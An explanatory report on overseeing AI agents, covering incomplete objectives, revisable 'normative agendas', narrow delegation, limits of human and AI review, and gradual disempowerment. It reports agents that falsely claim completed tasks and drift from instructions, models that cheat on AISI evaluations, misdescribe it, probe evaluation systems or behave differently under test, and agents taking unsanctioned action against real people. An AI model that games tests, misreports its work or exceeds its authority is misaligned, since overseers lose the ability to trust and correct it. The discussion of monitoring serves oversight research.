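Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare closing these gaps with more rules to writing a contract. A complete contract would specify what each party must do and what it receives in every possible situation. Economists and legal scholars have long considered such contracts practically impossible. Even a simple promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 leaves open what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

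Contracts have gaps because nobody can foresee every situation, and because working out and writing down the terms takes effort. A court may also be unable to verify some facts at a reasonable cost. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the same reasons apply to the objectives people give to machines, so gaps are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

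A rule about something measurable can make matters worse. If a garage pays its mechanics for each completed repair, they have a reason to recommend repairs that customers don't need. Similarly, requiring the secretary agent to answer every request within an hour could encourage quick refusals.

Human contracts work despite their gaps because they contain implied terms. Suppose a company pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and a vase is in her path. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around it because she expects that if she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot whose objective mentions only boxes has no reason to avoid the vase.

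A rule against breaking vases would not be enough to guide a robot that moves boxes. If the boxes contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need, breaking a vase may be right, but it may be wrong if those people regard the vase as sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that a robot needs some way to predict what the people around it would condemn.

Their 2018 paper concerns machines that pursue an explicit reward. Today's language models are trained on a vast amount of human writing, and most would probably guess that they should avoid the vase. But they don't recognise every implied term. Baum and colleagues cite research by Kilov and others in which language models did well on tidy descriptions of moral problems but struggled to pick out the morally relevant facts when these were buried in other detail, as they would be in a busy inbox.

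Economists also ask who should decide when a contract doesn't cover a situation. One standard answer is the party whose decisions outside the contract matter most to the joint result. For an AI agent working on someone's behalf, that is usually the person responsible for the work. She can decide only if the agent recognises that its instructions don't cover the situation and stops to ask her.

### An agenda that people revise

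Baum and colleagues accept that no set of instructions will be complete. They propose that the person responsible write a "normative agenda", a structured statement of what matters in the task, and revise it after each inspection of the agent's work. It has four parts:

| Part | What it specifies | What the research leader might write |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What to pursue, and what comes first in a conflict | Keep my correspondence up to date, but put students before the press |
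| Authorisation boundaries | What the agent may and may not do | You may decline meetings, but never send unpublished work outside the group |
| Considerations | Values and commitments for cases the rules don't settle | I am responsible for my students' progress |
| Escalation triggers | When to hand the decision back | Ask me before you refuse the same student twice in a month |

Software outside the agent can enforce many of the boundaries and triggers as hard limits, for example by blocking an attachment or counting refusals. The purposes and considerations depend on the agent's own judgement, so they are not limits in the strict sense. Baum and colleagues therefore want to combine training that makes the agent responsive to reasons, restrictions built into its decision process, and outside controls such as sandboxes and automatic alarms.

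The considerations work as defaults that new facts can overturn. The agent may normally decline an unsolicited request from a journalist, but not if the journalist turns out to be a long-standing collaborator of the research leader. Many defaults come from the leader's roles as a supervisor, colleague and employee, so she doesn't have to invent them all. But her roles can conflict, for example when a student needs urgent help on the day a report to her funder is due, and the agenda needs a rule for such cases.

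An agenda governs an agent only if a different agenda would change what the agent does. The research leader could test this by running the agent on a copy of last week's mail, once with the sentence about her students and once without it. If the agent refuses the same requests both times, the sentence has no effect.

When she inspects the agent's work, she may discover a commitment she never wrote down, such as giving priority to students. She may also find cases where two considerations conflicted and she hadn't specified in the agenda which should prevail. Other people, including the students, can object too. She then revises the agenda and the cycle starts again. Some inspections happen at the end of a working period or after a change in her job, while in others she looks for patterns over several months. Baum and colleagues don't expect her to reach a final version.

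Like other kinds of later review, this method suits harms that build up slowly and can be repaired. If the agent has already sent a secret to a competitor, revising the agenda can prevent only later leaks.

### How the agenda can fail

Baum and colleagues describe four failures, any of which could explain the neglected students. In a specification failure, the research leader never mentions supervision in the agenda. In a translation failure, she mentions it, but the system reduces her sentence to a cruder rule, such as one about emails that contain the word "thesis". In a compliance failure, the agent has usable instructions but doesn't follow them. In an inspection failure, nobody compares the record with the agenda.

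The distinction helps show who should fix the problem. An incomplete agenda or a skipped inspection is usually the research leader's fault. The company that provides the system is responsible for poor translation, poor compliance, and records that no person could realistically read.

The agents can also make inspection harder. Baum and colleagues cite a live test by Shapira and others that recorded eleven kinds of failure in AI agents. In some cases, agents reported that a task was complete when the state of the computer system showed it wasn't. An inspector therefore needs records independent of the agent's own account.

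A common criticism of this approach is that a well-written agenda and a neat archive of inspections could make it look as if someone is in charge when nobody is. Baum and colleagues reply that a real agenda, unlike a compliance checklist, contains reasons that can be weighed against each other. They add that a real inspection examines patterns across many actions, and that the person responsible has to answer for harm whether or not she has completed the paperwork.

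They concede that none of this prevents the illusion and say it only makes the illusion possible to identify, which still requires somebody to look. The research leader is in the best position to do so, but she may be the one who is deceived. Her students have a stronger motive, but they need access to the records and a recognised right to complain, which the theory assumes but doesn't provide. Running the agent with and without part of the agenda gives more convincing evidence of control than a well-kept archive, because it can show that an instruction has no effect.

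The theory also covers one person supervising one or more agents. Baum and colleagues leave out agents that negotiate with each other and people who share responsibility for the same agent, so they don't solve the problem of limits divided among many agents.

### Should the task shrink until the limits fit?

Under Zhu and Cai's principle of "justified delegation", people would give an agent only those tasks for which there is evidence that it is competent, stays within its authority, reveals what it has done and can return to a safe state when something goes wrong. Zhu and Cai present the principle as a guide to judgement, not a law derived from measurement. People following it might use a narrow agent widely if the evidence for it is strong, and give a more capable agent less authority if its actions are hard to check.

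The secretary agent could have a much narrower role. It might decline only meetings with strangers, pass every student's request to the research leader and never send an attachment. These limits would have prevented the neglect of her students and the spread of her manuscript. At two minutes each, the 15 student requests would take the research leader half an hour a week, and the agent could still deal with many of the other 45. In a research project, an agent could run approved procedures with fixed quantities while people chose the questions and drew the conclusions. Zhu and Cai find that the most credible results from robots and automated laboratories come from bounded settings like this, with strong outside checks.

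Narrowing requires less foresight than a complete list of limits if the list contains what the agent may do and everything else goes to a person. If the research leader forgets to list a harmless action, she gets an unnecessary question. With a list of prohibited actions, the agent may do something harmful that she forgot to include.

Permitted actions can still add up to harm. If the narrow agent declines meetings with strangers for a year, it may shut out talented applicants from universities where the research leader knows nobody. Several narrow agents that pass work to each other can also do together what none of them is permitted to do alone. Zhu and Cai themselves warn that requests that are each permitted can together produce a result that is not.

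AI agents need testing on narrow tasks too. Zhu and Cai describe a 2025 study of agents operating atomic-force microscopes, which map surfaces at a tiny scale. Agents that answered questions about the subject well did not always do the laboratory work well, and some departed from their instructions, which the researchers called "sleepwalking".

The main drawback of restricting an agent is the work it no longer does. A research agent may be valuable because it can choose the next experiment without waiting for anyone. A company that restricts its agents may also fall behind a rival that doesn't, as in the race between trading firms.

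The two proposals can work together. The research leader could use narrow hard limits for actions she cannot reverse, such as sending out a manuscript, and an agenda for work where she can correct mistakes, such as arranging her meetings. The difficult cases are tasks that could cause serious, irreversible harm and would be pointless if narrowed. Both proposals would, in practice, keep the agent from doing these tasks for now. Baum and colleagues would delay using the agent until people can oversee it properly, and Zhu and Cai would withhold the authority until evidence justifies it.

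## Can people still review what AI agents did, and change the limits?

The research leader can revise her agenda only if she knows what her agent has been doing. Baum and colleagues imagine the agent handling dozens of messages an hour, which could easily mean a thousand decisions a week. A company that runs many agents has far more to review. It needs people with the time and skill to find faults in the record and enough power to act on them.

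### How much can one person read?

Suppose the wholesaler now runs 20 agents, and each takes 500 actions in a working day. One employee reviews their records for six hours a day and spends two minutes on each action. The share she can read is

share reviewed = reviewing time / (agents × actions per agent × time per review)

which is 360 / (20 × 500 × 2), or 1.8%. Reading everything would take 333 hours a day, the work of about 56 reviewers. If the wholesaler doubles the number of agents and keeps one reviewer, the share falls to 0.9%.

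A random 1.8% sample has an 84% chance of including at least one of 100 identical errors, but only a 1.8% chance of including an error that happens once.

She could review finished tasks instead of single actions. If each agent completes 15 tasks a day and she spends ten minutes reviewing each task, she can check 36 of the 300, or 12%. But she can't tell from a finished task how the agent completed it. The order form may work even though the agent used another project's password.

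The amount of review a company needs also depends on which system it buys, and comparing systems on accuracy alone may not reveal the difference. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of how errors enter agents' work, reports a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. On the wholesaler's 300 daily tasks, that is a difference of 29 reviews, or almost five hours.

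Many organisations have not reached this volume. The same paper cites Pan and others' survey of 86 deployed systems, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. Short runs keep the record readable but limit how much work the agents save.

### What reviewers miss

People often miss faults in work that is in front of them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six programming tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants fixed the defect in only 28 of the 71 attempts with usable results (39%), even though the researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

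Participants missed the defect in 43 tasks, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a company can't identify bad reviews by asking reviewers how sure they are. Time spent was more informative. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time may have gone into repairing the code.

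Skill in the underlying work seemed to matter more than experience with agents. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Participants who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did. A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed half of the hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one in 11 when a faultless task came in between.

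A clearer display may help reviewers work faster without helping them find more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. With the usual long list of steps, they missed small errors that had large effects. With a new display that showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed, they found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. The speed still helps, because halving the time per review doubles the share that the wholesaler's employee can read.

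These rates may not hold for a company's reviewers. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that research on overseeing AI consists largely of theory and of controlled studies with mostly artificial checking tasks. Professional reviewers who know their own company's systems might do better than Dissanayake's participants, or they might do worse because they have thousands of records to read and nobody measures the result.

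### Does overseeing agents wear down the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that reviewers get worse over time because using AI erodes the abilities that oversight requires. In the paper's words, "oversight degrades the overseer". When an agent takes over the work that taught a person to judge it, that person has fewer chances to look for evidence, compare explanations or notice that something is odd. Bainbridge made a similar point about plant operators in 1983, and Mitchell and colleagues extend it to people who supervise agents.

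The most striking evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite is a 2025 study of colonoscopies in Poland. Before their clinics introduced AI assistance, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. But the study compared different patients in two periods, so something other than lost skill may explain part of the fall. In another study, people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker connectivity between brain regions while writing, but this doesn't show whether they had lost any ability. Mitchell and colleagues also cite *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, which found experienced developers assuming that an agent would do what its plan stated and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

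These studies make it plausible that people who hand over a task get worse at it. None of them followed reviewers of agents' records over several months to see whether their reviewing declined. Dissanayake's results give some indirect support for such a decline, since programming skill helped participants find defects, and a reviewer who loses that skill should find fewer.

Training could make the problem worse, because developers train models partly on what people approve. If tired reviewers approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training may produce more of them, which would make careful review harder. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and do not show that it has happened.

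Mitchell and colleagues also argue that people need to assess agents while they run, because reviewing outputs misses some errors and nobody can test every sequence of actions beforehand. If so, limits and later review would not be enough. But a later reviewer can read the agent's actions as well as its output. Watching live adds protection only if a person can recognise an error soon enough to prevent the harm, and Mitchell and colleagues say that agents produce material faster than people can meaningfully review it. Their case is more convincing for irreversible actions, which a company can hold for approval. Their remedies include such approvals, along with limits on what an agent may do alone, review of finished batches and later audits.

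Other remedies aim to preserve reviewers' skill by having them regularly do the underlying work without AI and rotate between assisted and unassisted tasks. If the wholesaler's employee spends three of her 30 weekly reviewing hours this way, the share she reads falls from 1.8% to 1.6%, which is a small loss if it keeps her able to recognise faults.

Some remedies keep her attentive during the review. She could write down her own decision before seeing the agent's, so that its answer doesn't influence hers. The company could also plant known errors in the records, much as airports add images of weapons to X-ray scans of baggage. If she misses too many, she takes a break, changes tasks or gets more training. However, a small test gives only a rough estimate of how many errors she catches. If she catches eight of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to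 60%.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance and that an employer might use the results to judge performance. Reviewers may then work to improve their scores without reviewing any better. Mitchell and colleagues also want companies to drop output targets that penalize careful checking, and to choose reviewers who gain nothing from an approval.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives the user a document to judge, while an agent acts, so the user has to keep track of a plan as it unfolds. They also argue that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The experiment with hidden defects gives the objection some support. Participants fixed 28% of the defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after Dissanayake and colleagues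 showed them how their earlier solutions performed. People may well adapt if they learn about their mistakes, but reviewers who miss a fault at work often never find out.

### Can AI do the first reading?

An AI reviewer could read all 10,000 of the wholesaler's daily actions and pass the suspicious ones to the employee. Suppose 20 of the actions are harmful, and the reviewer flags 80% of those and 1% of the harmless ones. The employee then has 116 actions to check, within her capacity of 180, and 16 of them are harmful. A random sample of 180 would include a harmful action only about once every three days. If the false alarm rate rose to 2%, she would have 216 to check and could not finish.

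*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says it is typical for one advanced agent to monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes as it plans. However, AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

An AI reviewer may make the same mistakes as the agent it reviews. If both models interpret "tidy up the supplier list" as permission to delete suppliers, the reviewer will approve the deletion. It may also miss the same things people miss, as Anthropic's classifier seemed to in the experiment with dangerous commands.

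The wholesaler would struggle to discover such misses by sampling. After checking the flagged actions, the employee has time to read 64 others a day. Only four of the 9,884 unflagged actions are harmful, so she would find one about every 39 working days, even if she recognised every harmful action she read. By planting errors, the wholesaler could measure the AI reviewer's miss rate for known kinds of error much sooner.

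Both reviewers also need an accurate record. A manager can ask an employee to explain a decision and clear up a misunderstanding. Baum and colleagues note that a conversation with an AI agent is not guaranteed to change how it behaves later, and its explanation may be wrong. AISI tested whether models cheated on cybersecurity evaluations and then asked them about it. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the models described their behaviour as wrong in fewer than half of cases. Even when they acknowledged what they had done, they often presented it as permitted.

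AISI used an AI monitor to count the cheating and compared its results with examples that people had identified by hand. It treats the counts as minimums because the monitor may have missed some cases. In one evaluation that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. This triggered a security alert, which did not depend on the model's own description of what it had done. Companies can similarly use network logs, bank records and file histories to check what an agent did, provided the agent cannot edit them.

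Some models have also detected that they were being tested and behaved differently as a result, so a good test result may not show how a model acts in ordinary use.

These difficulties seem to be growing. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how AI systems could become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had tested new models and found that many of the properties monitoring relies on were weakening, some faster than they had expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). Companies that rely on an AI reviewer should therefore retest it whenever they change the model behind their agents.

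### Who can still change the limits?

A reviewer's finding is useful only if somebody can act on it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose the power to act without any AI system seizing it. In its account, companies and governments serve people because people influence them directly, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because they need people to do their work, pay taxes and staff their police and armies. As AI takes over that work, institutions have less reason to respond to people, and strikes become less effective. The paper compares this with states funded by oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their citizens because they don't need their taxes.

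An institution in this position may lose the incentive to correct its AI systems. Companies that keep strict human oversight may lose business to those that hand over more decisions, as in the race between trading firms. The institution may also lose the ability to correct its systems. Workers and employers stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, sometimes before AI can replace them, and officials may find automated decisions too complex to review without still more AI. An oversight board could then keep meeting but have little influence over the systems that carry out its policies.

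The wholesaler could face a small version of this problem. Suppose its purchasing agents have a fault that costs $10,000 a month, and a tighter limit would send the affected orders to people. If the company still employs experienced buyers who can handle those orders for $6,000 a month, it will tighten the limit. If it has let them go and a contractor charges $15,000, it will leave the fault in place. The review works equally well in both cases, but in the second, the company's dependence on the agents makes the correction too expensive. If the fault harmed suppliers and cost the company nothing, the company would have even less reason to act.

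People might be slow to notice such a change across a whole economy. Kulveit and colleagues describe a version in which growth is strong and many people become richer while their influence over economic decisions shrinks.

Institutions can restrain each other, for instance when governments regulate companies or voters replace governments. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies can also influence governments and voters by spending their profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. A remedy may also move the problem elsewhere. If a government supports people who have lost their jobs to AI, they come to depend on the government while it no longer needs their taxes.

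*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in this account and in a similar one by Kasirzadeh. It points out that gradual scenarios assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power bit by bit. But if progress stalled for some years, or an accident led to a long pause, institutions would have time to rebuild skills and rewrite rules.

Another possible reply is that AI systems that faithfully served their users would warn them and help them keep their influence. Such alignment would probably make correction easier, since good advice could help people see the danger and agree on common rules, but it wouldn't guarantee correction. Kulveit and colleagues maintain that aligning each system with its designers' intentions is not enough, because competition could push owners towards a result that few people wanted even if every system did what its owner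 asked. For example, a perfectly obedient trading program would still skip its checks if the firm told it to.

The case for gradual disempowerment rests on reasoning and historical comparisons, and it is hard to say how likely disempowerment is. Experience in finance is more encouraging in one respect, because Citigroup tightened its limits within eleven days of its mistaken trade, and regulators that did not depend on its trading desk could investigate and fine the bank. Regulators would be less independent if they could understand a firm's records only by using the same AI systems as the firm.

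Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the problem with measures such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and how much money they spend without supervision. These would show how much people have delegated, but a company could delegate a lot and still be able to take the work back.

### Signs that people can still correct the system

An organisation's response to a problem gives more direct evidence. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine cybersecurity evaluation. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents internet access so they would have the same tools as a real attacker.

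The institute paused its highest-risk cybersecurity evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it then tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs its tests. It was ready to resume most of its evaluations about nine weeks after the discovery. A pause is easier for AISI than for a company, because AISI has no customers to lose to a rival. Still, the discovery led to stricter limits, and most of the work waited until they were in place.

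A company could keep a similar history of the problems its reviewers find, with the date of each one and of any change that followed. If reviewers reported 40 problems in a year when the company loosened 12 limits and tightened none, the reviews probably have little influence. If reviewers find no problems, the agents may be excellent or the reviewers may be inattentive, and planting errors for the reviewers to find can help show which.

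Managers also need to know that they can stop the agents they have now, which may differ from the ones they had when they installed the stop. To test this, the wholesaler could halt all 20 agents without warning on a busy morning and count the actions that still go through. At 10,000 actions in an eight-hour day, a stop that takes three minutes lets through about 60. The test should cover any other agents that the 20 have set to work. It should also check whether staff can tell which tasks are half finished, since they may have to complete or undo them by hand.

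A harder test is for the wholesaler's staff to handle purchasing without the agents for one day a month. If they get through 40% of the usual orders, the company can manage for a while by dealing with urgent ones first, but if they get through only 5%, its managers will find it very hard to act on any finding that requires switching the agents off. The percentage may also fall from one drill to the next as experienced buyers leave, and the agents' own records wouldn't show that decline.

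Keeping enough skilled staff for such a day costs money that a competitor can save. A regulator could require every firm that provides an essential service to run the drill, which would limit how dependent any of them could become on AI agents. The regulator would have to decide how much of the service people must be able to keep running, and for how long.
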